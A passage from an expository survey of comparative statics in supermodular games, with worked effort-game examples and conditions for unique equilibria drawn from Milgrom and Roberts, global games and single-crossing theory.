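| 5 | 1 | 5.313 | 4.625 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.313 | 4.656 |
| Limit | | 5.333 | 4.667 |

Move 1 is the direct effect, and it accounts for 1 of the 1.33 units by which player 1's effort rises. The rest of that rise, and all of player 2's, is the indirect effect. Each time player 1 replies, the remaining distance to 5.33 falls to a quarter of what it was.

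Feedback is stronger when the parameter affects everyone. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) gives a formula for a symmetric game with many small players. At a stable equilibrium, the total effect equals the direct effect divided by 1 − r′, where r′ is the slope of the best reply to the average action. The same formula works for the two-player effort game, where r′ is 0.5. If both a_1 and a_2 rise by 1, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the equilibrium moves from (4, 4) to (6, 6).

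How long the process takes depends on the action sets. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, count the steps for an increasing map on a grid, where each point is a list of d numbers with N possible values each. Applying the map repeatedly from the lowest point reaches a fixed point after at most (N − 1)·d steps, because every step before then raises at least one number. On a continuous range, there is no general bound on the number of steps needed to get close to the fixed point.

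Without continuity, even the limit may not be an equilibrium. Suppose each player's best reply is 2 plus half the partner's effort when that effort is below 4, and 6 when it is 4 or more. Starting from no effort, simultaneous replies go from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and approach 4. But the best reply to 4 is 6, so (4, 4) is not an equilibrium. To reach the equilibrium at (6, 6), the players have to continue from the limit. This is why Lippman and his co-authors used "transfinitely iterated" play, which can go on after infinitely many rounds.

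Vives and Vravosinos point out that if the old game has several equilibria, the upward process works from any of them. The equilibrium it reaches can depend on which one it starts from. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) traces such one-directional adjustment back at least to Topkis in 1979, and uses it to find the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach from a given starting point.

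### When a change helps one player and discourages another

Suppose a government taxes player 2's effort to subsidize player 1's. In the effort game, this raises a_1 and lowers a_2, say from (2, 2) to (3, 1). The new pair is neither above nor below the original, so the theorem does not apply. The outcome depends on the sizes of the two changes, as the equilibria below show for a_1 = 3 and various cuts in a_2.

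| Cut in a_2 | New equilibrium | Change from (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (5.17, 4.33) | both rise |
| 0.5 | (5, 4) | player 1 rises, player 2 stays |
| 1 | (4.67, 3.33) | player 1 rises, player 2 falls |
| 2 | (4, 2) | player 1 stays, player 2 falls |
| 3 | (3.33, 0.67) | both fall |

If the cut is small, player 1's extra effort encourages player 2 more than the tax discourages them. If it is large, player 2 does so little that player 1 also reduces effort, despite the subsidy. Supermodularity alone does not determine which row applies.

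The theorem still gives bounds, because one can change the parameters one at a time. When a_1 rises by 1 and a_2 falls by 1, the new equilibrium must lie below (5.33, 4.67), the equilibrium with only the subsidy, where the parameters are (3, 2). It must also lie above (3.33, 2.67), the equilibrium with only the tax, where they are (2, 1). The new equilibrium is (4.67, 3.33), but the bounds also allow points at which both players do more than before and points at which both do less.

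### Play by players who only rule out bad actions

The comparison so far is between equilibria, but people playing a game for the first time may have no reason to expect each other to choose equilibrium actions. Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 5 shows that, in supermodular games, assumptions much weaker than equilibrium play lead to the same bounds.

An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns strictly more whatever the other players do. A rational player never uses one. If everyone knows this, they can delete such actions and repeat the process in the smaller game, where more actions may be strictly dominated. By Theorem 5, each player has a largest and a smallest surviving action when this process is complete. The players' largest surviving actions together form the largest equilibrium, and their smallest form the smallest equilibrium.

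To see why, suppose the players have already narrowed the possible actions to those between a low list and a high list, and that each action is a single number. Let r be one player's largest best reply to the high list, and take any action z above r. Against the high list, z earns strictly less than r. By increasing differences, the gain from moving up from r to z is no larger against any lower list, so z earns strictly less than r against everything that remains possible. The player can therefore delete z and, by the same argument, every action below the smallest best reply to the low list. If an action has several parts, z may exceed r in only some of them, and supermodularity then implies that the combination z∧r dominates z.

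In the original effort game, every best reply is 2 plus half the partner's effort. Efforts can initially be anywhere between 0 and 10, so best replies lie between 2 and 7, and the first round eliminates all efforts outside that range. Best replies to the remaining efforts lie between 3 and 5.5. The next ranges are 3.5 to 4.75 and 3.75 to 4.375. Each range is half as wide as the one before, and only an effort of 4 survives every round. A game is dominance solvable if only one action per player survives. Theorem 5 implies that every supermodular game with a unique equilibrium is dominance solvable.

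The theorem also applies to other solution concepts. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players' actions, where that belief involves only actions that are themselves rationalizable. All rationalizable actions survive the deletion process, as do all actions used in mixed equilibria, where players randomize, and in correlated equilibria, where they act on signals that may be related. A supermodular game with a unique pure-strategy equilibrium therefore has no other mixed or correlated equilibria. For mixed equilibria, Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, obtain the same bounds without requiring continuous payoffs.

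Milgrom and Roberts state Theorem 6 for the largest and smallest surviving actions, and obtain the result on equilibria as a corollary. If a game has a unique equilibrium before and after the parameter rises, players who only reason through the deletions will not choose lower actions afterwards. This makes the prediction much more robust, although the reasoning can be long. In the effort game, it takes six rounds of deletion to bring every remaining effort within 0.1 of 4, and each round assumes that players know a little more about what their partner knows.

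When a game has several equilibria, the bounds can be loose. In the whole-number version of the effort game, the efforts 3, 4 and 5 all survive. One player may choose 3 and the other 5, each expecting the other to match, even though (3, 5) is not an equilibrium. If the lowest and highest possible actions are both equilibria, the theorem excludes no actions.

### Learning by experience

Players who repeat a game can also reach equilibrium by learning. In Cournot's 1838 model, each player assumes that the others will do what they did last time. Milgrom and Roberts criticize this assumption as arbitrary and say it makes players extremely foolish, since they never notice regular patterns that can arise in their forecasting errors. In George Brown's "fictitious play" of 1951, players expect each action as often as it has occurred in the past. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that this converges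 to an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can cycle forever in other games.

Milgrom and Roberts instead study a broad class of learning rules, which they call adaptive dynamics, in which players eventually stop relying on the distant past. For any date T, there must be a later date after which each player's choices are justified by what the others have done since T. A choice is justified if no other action would have done better against every combination of actions in the range of the others' play since T, or if it lies between actions that meet this test. For example, if one rival has recently charged between 2 and 3 and another between 4 and 5, a firm may choose a best reply to any forecast within those ranges. The class includes Cournot's rule, fictitious play and Bayesian learning.

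Their Theorem 8 shows that adaptive play in a supermodular game converges to the range between the smallest and largest equilibria. The proof follows the deletion process. Play eventually stays between the smallest best replies to the lowest actions and the largest best replies to the highest actions. Once players respond only to past play within that range, their choices fall within the next, narrower range, and so on. If the equilibrium is unique, play converges to it from any starting point.

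After a_1 rises to 3, players in the effort game therefore move towards (5.33, 4.67) even if they don't respond in the orderly way shown in the table of moves. A player who expects the partner's effort to equal its long-run average also gets there, but slowly if there is a long history at 4. The result assumes that the parameter then stays fixed for long enough. Milgrom and Roberts accept that real games usually have imperfect precedents, so people combine reasoning with observation. They find supermodular games attractive because both approaches give the same bounds.

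In one of their examples, each manager on a team controls part of a firm's operations, all of them want to maximize the firm's profit, and their decisions are complements. The most profitable plan is an equilibrium, since no manager can improve on it alone. If it is the only equilibrium, managers who adapt to one another will reach it without explicit coordination, but if there are others, they may settle on a worse one.

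### Do higher actions make the players better off?

In a supermodular game, players may gain or lose from one another's actions, so Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 7 adds the assumption needed to compare payoffs. Russell Cooper and Andrew John proved an earlier version in 1988 for economies stuck at low activity.

If y and z are equilibria of the same game, with y above z, and a player's payoff never falls when the others' actions rise, then the player is at least as well off at y as at z. The payoff would not fall if the others moved up to y while the player kept the action from z, and the player's action in y does at least as well because it is a best reply. It is enough to check the assumption at the player's lowest action, because increasing differences extend it to all higher actions. If instead the player's payoff never rises with the others' actions, the player is at least as well off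 at z, and it is enough to check the highest action.

When all players benefit from one another's actions, everyone prefers the largest equilibrium. When some benefit and others suffer, they disagree about which equilibrium is best. In Milgrom and Roberts's example of technology adoption, players served badly by the old technology prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, and those served well by it prefer the one with the least.

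Theorem 7 compares equilibria at a fixed parameter value, but its argument also works across a parameter change for any player whose payoff doesn't contain the parameter. When a_1 rises from 2 to 3, player 2's payoff rises from 8 to 10.89 because player 1 works harder, which makes player 2's own effort more productive. Player 1's payoff rises from 8 to 14.22 because of both the higher a_1 and player 2's extra effort.

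Now suppose that each unit of effort also lowers the partner's payoff by 10, as it might if the efforts were weapons. Best replies stay the same, so the equilibrium still moves from (4, 4) to (5.33, 4.67). But both payoffs fall from −32, player 1's to −32.4 and player 2's to −42.4. Player 1 ends up worse off despite a higher return to effort, because the loss from player 2's extra effort exceeds the gain from that return.

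Even when players benefit from one another's actions, the largest equilibrium is usually not the best outcome they could achieve. Players ignore how their own effort benefits others, so in smooth games they could typically all gain by doing more than in any equilibrium. In the original effort game, if both players make the same effort e, each earns (2 + 0.5e)·e − e²/2 = 2e. Each would therefore earn 20 if both made the maximum effort of 10, compared with 8 in equilibrium. They would need a way to enforce this, since the best reply to a partner's effort of 10 is only 7.

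## 1984 to 2026: what leaves only one equilibrium, and what fails with several

The theorem on rising equilibria is clearest when a game has one equilibrium, but supermodularity does not guarantee that. The effort game has one equilibrium if efforts vary continuously and three if they must be whole numbers. Uniqueness must therefore be proved separately, and most known proofs assume a limit on how strongly players respond to one another. Milgrom and Roberts report that Hervé Moulin and Douglas Bernheim were already working in 1984 on how dominance solvability relates to the stability of repeated best replies.

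### Players who respond weakly to one another

Suppose each action is a single number and each player always has one best reply, which varies smoothly with the others' actions. For each player, add up the slopes of that best reply with respect to every other player's action. If every sum is always at most some fixed number below 1, a supermodular game has only one equilibrium.

To see why, suppose there were two equilibria. Then the largest and smallest equilibria differ. Let player n be the one whose action differs most between them, by d. Everyone else's action differs by at most d, so player n's best reply differs by at most r·d, which is less than d. But player n plays a best reply in both equilibria, so that reply must differ by exactly d, a contradiction.

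In an effort game with N players, each responding with slope b to every other player, the condition is b(N − 1) < 1. At b = 0.5 it holds for two players and fails for three. The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. If a_i = 2 for all three players, the only equilibrium still has everyone at the limit of 10.

The same condition makes the joint best reply a contraction, a map that shrinks the distance between any two lists of actions by at least a fixed proportion. By the contraction mapping theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point, and repeated replies converge to it from any starting point. This argument also covers games that are not supermodular if the absolute values of the slopes are summed.

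The sums depend on the units of measurement. Suppose player 1's best reply is 0.5 + 1.5x_2 and player 2's is 0.5 + 0.5x_1. The slope of 1.5 fails the test, yet (5, 3) is the only equilibrium. If player 1's effort is measured in units 1.8 times as large, the slopes become about 0.83 and 0.9, and the game passes. A test that does not depend on units uses the spectral radius of the matrix of slopes, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. A spectral radius below 1 is enough for uniqueness, and here it is the square root of 1.5 × 0.5, or about 0.87.

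*The relationship between stability and uniqueness* (Hefti, 2014) shows that in well-behaved smooth games it is enough to check such conditions at the equilibria. With two players, a graph of player 1's reply to player 2's reply to x_1 shows why. If this continuous curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, it must cross the diagonal, and each crossing is an equilibrium. At a stable equilibrium the slope is below 1, so the curve crosses from above to below. It cannot do that twice without crossing back in between. The crossing back has a slope of at least 1, so that equilibrium is not stable. Therefore, if every equilibrium is stable, there is only one. Hefti also proves the converse, that a unique equilibrium is stable, for two classes of games with upward-sloping best replies: symmetric games and games in which only the sum of actions matters.

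An equilibrium can be unique even when the joint best reply is not a contraction. In *A New Sufficient Condition for Uniqueness in Continuous Games*, Hogan gives the example of firms choosing output under linear demand, where each best reply has slope −0.5 with respect to each rival's output. With three or more firms, the joint best reply is not a contraction under any of the usual measures of distance, but the equilibrium is unique. For a map from the line to itself, a slope that stays below 1 by some margin is enough for uniqueness. Repeated replies converge if the slope also stays above −1.

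Hogan adds players one at a time and obtains a condition on the determinants of I − J, where J is the matrix of slopes and I is the identity matrix. For two players, the condition is that the product of their slopes stays below 1. When slopes are constant and none is negative, Hogan's test is equivalent to the spectral-radius test, by a standard fact about non-negative matrices. Hogan's test applies to more games, but this advantage is therefore mostly useful for games with strategic substitutes.

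An analyst can also work directly with payoffs, without solving for best replies. Write f_nn for the second derivative of player n's payoff in the player's own action, and f_nm for the cross-derivative with player m's action. By the calculus method, the slope of n's best reply with respect to x_m is −f_nm/f_nn. The slopes sum to less than 1 when

f_nn + Σ f_nm < 0, summing over all other players m.

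Economists call this a dominant-diagonal condition because f_nn lies on the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives and is larger in absolute value than the sum of the other entries in its row. In the effort game, the condition is again −1 + b(N − 1) < 0.

### The shortcut for symmetric games

A game is symmetric if exchanging the players' roles leaves it unchanged. In a symmetric supermodular game, all players choose the same action in the largest equilibrium. If one player chose a higher action than another, swapping their actions would give a second equilibrium in which the other player's action was higher than in the largest one, which is impossible. The same holds for the smallest equilibrium. So if only one symmetric equilibrium exists, the largest and smallest equilibria coincide and there are no others. An analyst can therefore check for uniqueness by solving one equation for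 the common action, however many players there are.

Milgrom and Roberts use this shortcut for an arms race between two identical countries, each choosing a stock of weapons for every year. A country's yearly benefit B depends on its lead over the other, and its cost C depends on how much it invests that year. In a symmetric equilibrium the lead is always zero, so an extra weapon is worth B′(0) in each year that it lasts. If a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year, and countries discount each further year by a factor ρ, an extra unit of investment is worth

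B′(0) / [1 − ρ(1 − δ)]

in total. Countries invest until the marginal cost equals this amount, which is the same every year. If marginal cost rises with investment, only one level fits. The game therefore has a unique equilibrium, although each action is an infinite list of numbers.

### Why price competition has one equilibrium

Competing firms usually differ in their costs and in the appeal of their products, so the symmetric shortcut does not apply. Milgrom and Roberts prove uniqueness for two standard models of demand with a dominant-diagonal argument. In the first, the logit model, firm n's share of customers is

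s_n = k_n·e^(−μp_n) / Σ_j k_j·e^(−μp_j)

where p_n is its price, k_n reflects the appeal of its product, and μ > 0 measures how sensitive customers are to price. Firm n has a cost of c_n per unit and never charges less than that.

The first step is to take the logarithm of profit, which leaves every best reply unchanged. Profit itself can violate increasing differences when a firm has a small share and a large margin. Log profit is log(p_n − c_n) + log s_n, plus a constant. Its slope in the firm's own price is

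G_n = 1/(p_n − c_n) − μ(1 − s_n)

A higher price at firm m sends some customers to firm n and so raises G_n. The cross-derivative is μ²·s_n·s_m, which is positive, so the game in log profits is supermodular.

Suppose every firm raises its price by the same amount. Logit shares depend only on price differences, so they don't change, and G_n falls only because the margin p_n − c_n is larger. The derivatives of G_n with respect to all prices, including firm n's own, therefore sum to −1/(p_n − c_n)², which is negative, as the dominant-diagonal condition requires.

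To prove uniqueness, suppose there are two equilibria. Let L_m and H_m be firm m's prices in the smallest and largest equilibria, and let n be the firm with the biggest gap, d = H_n − L_n.

1. At the low prices, firm n could charge more but does not gain from doing so, so G_n ≤ 0. At the high prices, it could charge less but does not gain from that either, so G_n ≥ 0. Between the two equilibria, G_n therefore cannot fall overall.
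2. Move all prices along the straight line from L to H. The rate at which G_n changes is the sum over all firms m of (∂G_n/∂p_m)·(H_m − L_m).
3. No gap exceeds d, and the rivals' derivatives are all positive. Replacing every gap by d can therefore only increase the sum, so the rate of change is at most −d/(p_n − c_n)², where p_n is firm n's price at that point on the line.
4. So G_n falls all the way along the line, which contradicts the first step.

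The second model has constant-elasticity demand, in which firm n sells an amount proportional to p_n^(r−1) / Σ_j p_j^r, with r < 0. The same proof works if the firms choose the logarithms of their prices. Equal percentage increases in all prices leave market shares unchanged, so the only term in the slope that changes is p_n/(p_n − c_n), which falls as the price rises. Milgrom and Roberts also prove uniqueness for linear demand and, with extra restrictions, for translog demand, a flexible form.

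A higher c_n raises G_n and does not change G for the other firms. Since the equilibrium is unique, an increase in one firm's cost cannot lower any firm's price. Suppose two logit firms have equal appeal, μ = 1 and costs of 1, so each charges 3. If firm 1's cost rises to 2 and its rival still charges 3, firm 1's best price is about 3.57. In the new equilibrium, firm 1 charges about 3.72 and firm 2 about 3.39, even though firm 2's cost has not changed.

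### The multiplier

When best replies are linear, there is an exact formula for how much each action rises. Put the players' actions in a list x and their individual terms in a list a, and let B be the matrix of slopes, with zeros on its diagonal. An equilibrium inside the limits on actions satisfies x = a + Bx, so x = (I − B)⁻¹a. If a changes by Δa, then

Δx = (I − B)⁻¹Δa = Δa + BΔa + B²Δa + …

The series adds up the rounds of responses. The term Δa is the direct effect, BΔa is the players' response to it, and B²Δa is their response to that response. If no entry of Δa is negative, every entry in the series is at least zero, so no action falls. The series converges when the spectral radius of B is below 1, which is also the earlier condition for uniqueness.

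A player can be affected by someone they do not respond to directly. Suppose player 2 responds only to player 1, and player 3 only to player 2, each with a slope of 0.5. If a_1 rises by 1, player 1's action rises by 1, player 2's by 0.5 and player 3's by 0.25. Player 3's increase comes entirely from the B² term.

With two players who respond to each other with slope b, the formula gives these effects:

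| b | Player 1, if a_1 rises by 1 | Player 2, if a_1 rises by 1 | Each player, if a_1 and a_2 rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 100 |

As b approaches 1, each round of replies is almost as large as the one before, so the rounds take longer to die out and add up to more. The two best-reply lines also become nearly parallel, so a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. At b = 1 they are parallel, and if a_1 = a_2 = 0 they coincide, so every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium.

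Large multipliers therefore tend to appear just before uniqueness fails. They also make the predicted size of the effect sensitive to small errors in measuring b. If b is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the last column of the table doubles from 10 to 20, though the direction of the effect stays the same. In practice, the limits on actions also cap the largest effects.

Above b = 1 the series diverges, although the inverse matrix still exists. Suppose each best reply is −4 + 2x_j, kept between 0 and 10. The equilibria are (0, 0), (4, 4) and (10, 10). If a_1 rises from −4 to −3, the middle equilibrium falls to about (3.67, 3.33). The inverse matrix correctly gives this change, but players who start at (4, 4) and keep best-replying to each other would move up towards (10, 10).

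### Private information that differs widely between players

Some games have several equilibria when everyone knows the payoffs and only one when players have private information. In a Bayesian game, a player's private information is called their type, and a strategy specifies an action for each type. Yildiz explains that, with finitely or countably many types, one can treat each type as a separate player. If the payoffs are supermodular, the enlarged game is too, so it has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, which may still differ.

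Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, give a condition under which only one equilibrium exists. The gain from a higher action must rise with a player's own type at a rate of at least φ₁ and change with the others' strategies at a rate of at most φ₂. If φ₂ < φ₁, the best-reply map is a contraction, so the equilibrium is unique, and in it higher types never choose lower actions.

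Suppose two players each decide whether to invest. Investing costs 1.5 and yields the player's type t, plus 1 if the other player also invests. Not investing yields 0. The types are independent, and every value between 0 and 2 is equally likely. Each player then invests if their type is above some threshold. If the other's threshold is τ, the other invests with probability (2 − τ)/2, so a player is indifferent at the type

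1.5 − (2 − τ)/2 = 0.5 + τ/2

When one player's threshold moves, the other player's moves by half as much. The only equilibrium has both thresholds at 1.

If the types instead lie between 0.75 and 1.25, there are several equilibria, because even the lowest type gains 0.25 from investing when the other player always invests, and even the highest type loses 0.25 when the other never does. The narrower range makes the other player's behaviour more sensitive to their threshold. In this example, the contraction condition holds when the range of types is wider than 1.

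With types between 0 and 2, the game has one equilibrium, so the comparison works as in any other such game. If the cost of investing falls from 1.5 to 1.4 for both players, both thresholds fall from 1 to 0.8, so more types invest. If only one player's threshold could adjust, it would fall to 0.9.

Mason and Valentinyi's condition for a unique equilibrium requires that players differ a lot and that each player can't infer too much about the others' types from their own. It does not require strategic complements.

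### Global games: very small differences in information

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that uniqueness can also arise when players' information is almost the same. In a global game, players receive slightly noisy signals about a state that determines everyone's payoffs.

In a variant of the investment example, a common state θ replaces the players' types. If both players know θ and it lies between 0.5 and 1.5, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does. Whatever the other player does, investing is better if θ is above 1.5 and worse if it is below 0.5. In a second variant, each player sees only θ plus a small independent error, and has no prior reason to favour one value of θ over another.

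Suppose players with signals above some level k are certain to invest, where k starts at 1.5. A player whose signal is exactly k thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below k, so the other invests with probability at least one half, and investing is worth at least k − 1.5 + 0.5 = k − 1. This is positive if k is above 1, so players with slightly lower signals also invest, and k falls until it reaches 1. The same reasoning from below rules out investment at signals under 1. When the errors are tiny, both players invest if θ is above 1 and neither does if it is below.

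Cutting the cost from 1.5 to 1.4 lowers this threshold from 1 to 0.9, so both players now invest in states between 0.9 and 1, where neither did before. If the players knew θ exactly, investing and not investing would both be equilibria in those states at either cost, so the theorem would not determine whether they switch.

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends uniqueness to games with any number of players and actions. As the noise vanishes, only one strategy profile survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies. Which profile survives may depend on details of the noise, although the paper gives conditions on payoffs under which it does not. Without those conditions, an analyst may have to know the distribution of the noise, which is hard to observe, to predict what players will do.

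Mason and Valentinyi point out that their route to a unique equilibrium needs large differences between players, whereas global games need small and closely related ones. Adding some private information to a game is therefore not enough to make its equilibrium unique, as the case with types between 0.75 and 1.25 shows.

Some recent work considers games in which players are uncertain about every entry of the payoff table, so the signal is a long list of numbers. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) builds on a theorem by Rafael Veiel, whose thesis, *Essays on Information Economics* (2025), opens with a chapter on the limits of global games. By this theorem, a two-player supermodular game with quasiconcave payoffs has a unique limit as the noise vanishes if it has no better-response cycles. In such a cycle, players take turns switching to strictly better actions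 and end up where they began.

Golden proves that there are no cycles when each player's payoff is a product f(own action)·g(other's action). Supermodularity lets us take both factors to be increasing, so only the sign of g determines whether a player wants to move up or down. If both players want to move in the same direction, each move gives the other more reason to continue, so they never return. If they want to move in opposite directions, they do so until one of them reverses, after which both move the same way.

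This product form is a strong restriction, and even the effort game does not have it, because effort has a cost that does not depend on the partner. But the effort game has no cycles either. Whenever a player changes their own effort, their payoff changes by exactly as much as the function

a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 + b·x_1·x_2 − x_1²/2 − x_2²/2

A cycle would have to raise this function at every step and still return to its starting value. Golden also shows that some supermodular games do have cycles. In the example, each player has three actions, each payoff is a sum of two products, and the cycle has six moves. No two-player supermodular game has a cycle of four moves.

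Uniqueness in a global game can also fail when someone intervenes in secret. In Lukyanov and Yosifov's *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (2026), traders attack a currency, and a defender with private information can pay to protect it. The traders do not see the defence, which occurs only at intermediate values of the defender's signal. Without a defender, the payoff to a trader at the cutoff falls steadily as the cutoff changes, so it reaches zero only once. The expected loss from the defence can make that payoff rise over a middle range, which allows several equilibria.

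### An equilibrium that falls when everyone's return rises

If several equilibria remain, the theorem covers only the largest and smallest. Yildiz illustrates the problem with Diamond's search model, in which each person's best reply to average effort x is θ·g(x), where θ is the value of a match. If g(x) = x² and effort is limited to between 0 and 1, the best reply is min(1, θx²). A higher θ never lowers anyone's return to effort.

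For θ above 1, the equilibria are the three solutions of x = min(1, θx²), which are 0, 1/θ and 1. When θ rises from 1.25 to 2, the equilibria at 0 and 1 stay in place and the middle one falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though searching becomes more rewarding at every positive level of effort by others.

It would be a mistake to conclude that people at 0.8 would search less. If θ rises to 2, the best reply to 0.8 is the maximum effort of 1, so they would search more. The middle equilibrium is a tipping point between two outcomes. If average effort starts above it, repeated replies lead to 1, and if effort starts below it, they lead to 0. A higher θ lowers the effort needed to reach the better outcome. Starting from 0.6, for example, the replies are:

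| Round | θ = 1.25 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1 |

Players may also do less because they switch equilibria. In the whole-number effort game with a_1 = a_2 = 2, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose 3, for both to choose 4, or for both to choose 5. If a_1 and a_2 both rise to 2.5, the equilibrium efforts become 4, 5 and 6. Every equilibrium has moved up by one, but players who used to coordinate on 5 might now coordinate on 4. The theorem does not rule this out, because it does not determine which equilibrium is played.

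### Stability as a way to choose

Samuelson's idea of using stability to find the direction of a change became known as the correspondence principle. Honkapohja (2003) dates it to articles from 1941 and 1942 and describes it as a standard tool of the 1950s and 1960s. Echenique (2002), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, applied it to games with strategic complements. He showed that a higher parameter sets off learning that leads to higher actions, and that any prediction that the equilibrium does not rise with the parameter must rely on unstable equilibria.

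The reason is easiest to see when all players choose the same number and the predicted equilibrium e(t) falls continuously as t rises. If t′ is slightly above t, then e(t′) is slightly below e(t). Suppose play starts at e(t′) while the parameter is t. Players have no reason to move up, because e(t′) is an equilibrium at t′ and lowering the parameter cannot raise best replies. They either stay at e(t′) or move further down. Such starting points exist arbitrarily close to e(t), so e(t) is unstable. In the search game at θ = 1.25, for instance, the best reply to 0.77 is about 0.74, so effort moves away from 0.8.

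Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, gives a more cautious version. In it, some predictions that do not rise with the parameter must select unstable equilibria and, under further regularity conditions, predictions that do rise select stable ones. Together, these results make the middle equilibrium of the search game a poor forecast of behaviour, but they do not help an analyst choose among several stable equilibria.

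### Which equilibria players can reach

When a game has several equilibria, the starting point can determine which one players reach. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Philip Neary, November 2026) examines where players can end up if they start from a given list of actions and revise one at a time, each choosing their best reply. It assumes that best replies are unique and mostly considers games with two actions, low and high.

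Players reach the lowest reachable equilibrium if they first move only down, until nobody wants to move lower, and then move only up. Moving up first and then down leads to the highest. Each phase ends at the same point whichever eligible player moves first. All reachable equilibria lie between these two, but some equilibria in that range may be unreachable. The range can shrink as players revise their choices, but it never widens.

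In Neary's example, six players are connected in a network, and each prefers the high action if more than 60% of their neighbours choose it. Player 2 is linked to players 3, 4 and 6, player 6 to player 1, and player 4 to player 5. There are four equilibria. Everybody chooses the high action in one, and nobody does in another. In the third, players 2, 3, 4 and 5 choose it, and in the fourth, players 1, 2, 3 and 6 do.

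Suppose players 2, 4, 5 and 6 start with the high action. The lowest reachable equilibrium is then the one where nobody chooses it, and the highest is the one where everybody does. Much depends on who moves first:

- If player 1 moves first, they switch to the high action, and everybody must end up choosing it.
- If player 3 moves first, they also switch up, and the outcome in which nobody chooses the high action is no longer possible.
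- If player 6 moves first, they switch down, and the outcome in which everybody chooses it is no longer possible.

If players are at an equilibrium when a parameter rises, they only move up, as in the earlier proof by upward replies. The lowest and highest equilibria they can reach are then the same, so the order of moves no longer affects the outcome.

Suppose the high action becomes more attractive, so that players prefer it once more than 45% of their neighbours choose it. If players 2, 3, 4 and 5 were choosing it before, player 6 now joins them, because half of player 6's neighbours choose it, and player 1 follows. If players 1, 2, 3 and 6 were choosing it, player 4 joins and then player 5. In both cases, everyone ends up choosing the high action. If no player was choosing it before, none has a reason to start.

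## 1994 to 2026: weaker conditions, strict increases and the choice of order

Topkis's theorem assumes more than its conclusion needs. Suppose a player gains 3 by switching from a low action to a high one when a parameter is low, and gains 1 when the parameter is high. The gain shrinks as the parameter rises, so the payoff violates increasing differences. But the player chooses the high action at both values, because the best choice depends only on whether the gain is positive.

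Equilibria depend only on how each player ranks their own actions when the others' actions are fixed. In *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, Kukushkin (2009) recalls that Olga Bondareva wanted to define games so that players cannot compare outcomes that differ in anyone else's choice. He finds this view extreme but thinks it has some merit.

### Conditions that use only rankings

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replaced both of Topkis's conditions with weaker ones about rankings. In place of increasing differences, they use the single-crossing property. For any x′ above x and t′ above t,

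if f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t), then f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′)

and the same must hold with > in place of both ≥ signs. As t rises, the gain from the higher action may shrink, but once it is positive it must stay positive.

In place of supermodularity, they use quasi-supermodularity. For any x and y,

if f(x) ≥ f(x∧y), then f(x∨y) ≥ f(y)

and again the same must hold with > signs. So if raising some parts of an action is worthwhile, it must remain worthwhile when the other parts are higher.

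Replacing the payoff with an increasing function of itself changes neither condition. For instance, profit in the logit pricing game has the single-crossing property at prices above cost because its logarithm has increasing differences.

Milgrom and Shannon proved that the set of best choices rises, in the strong set order, whenever the parameter or the set of available actions rises, if and only if the payoff is quasi-supermodular in x and has the single-crossing property in x and t. The proof that these conditions are sufficient follows the same four steps as for Topkis's theorem, with rankings in place of differences. Take a best choice x at t and a best choice x′ at a higher t′. Since x is at least as good as x∧x′ at t, quasi-supermodularity implies that x∨x′ is at least as good as x′ at t, and single crossing implies that this also holds at t′. So x∨x′ is also a best choice at t′. The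 strict-inequality parts of the two conditions imply in the same way that x∧x′ is a best choice at t.

The proof from Tarski's theorem relies only on best replies rising, so a unique equilibrium still cannot fall if payoffs meet these weaker conditions and are suitably continuous.

The conditions are necessary only if the conclusion has to hold for every set of available actions. If single crossing fails for some pair of actions, the best choices do not rise when the player has only those two to choose from. But most games have fixed action sets, and Kukushkin points out that best replies can then rise without quasi-supermodularity. He shows that quasi-supermodularity is necessary in another sense. If a player's ranking lacks it, there is some single-crossing change to that ranking, and some sublattice of actions, for which the best choices fail to rise.

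### What can go wrong when payoffs are added

The sum of two functions with increasing differences also has increasing differences, but the sum of two functions with the single-crossing property may not have that property. In the opening example, suppose we subtract 2 from the payoff to the high action at every parameter value. The added term has the single-crossing property because it always favours the low action. But the net gain from the high action is now 1 at the low parameter value and −1 at the high one, so the player switches from the high action to the low one as the parameter rises.

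The same thing can happen whenever a gain shrinks as t rises, because a fixed cost can fall between the original gain and the smaller one. Increasing differences are therefore necessary and sufficient for the conclusion to hold for every added cost that does not depend on t and every set of available actions.

The sum of two payoffs can still have the single-crossing property. Suppose one part of the payoff favours the higher action and another part favours the lower one. The sum favours the higher action when the ratio of the loss to the gain is below 1, so it keeps the property if that ratio never rises with t. In the example, the ratio rises from 2/3 to 2, and the sum loses the property.

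Quasi-supermodularity has the same weakness. Amir and Rietzke note that even adding or subtracting an increasing function of a single variable can destroy it. Suppose that raising one part of an action gains 3 when another part is low and 1 when it is high. Both gains are positive, but if the increase costs 2, it is worthwhile only when the other part is low.

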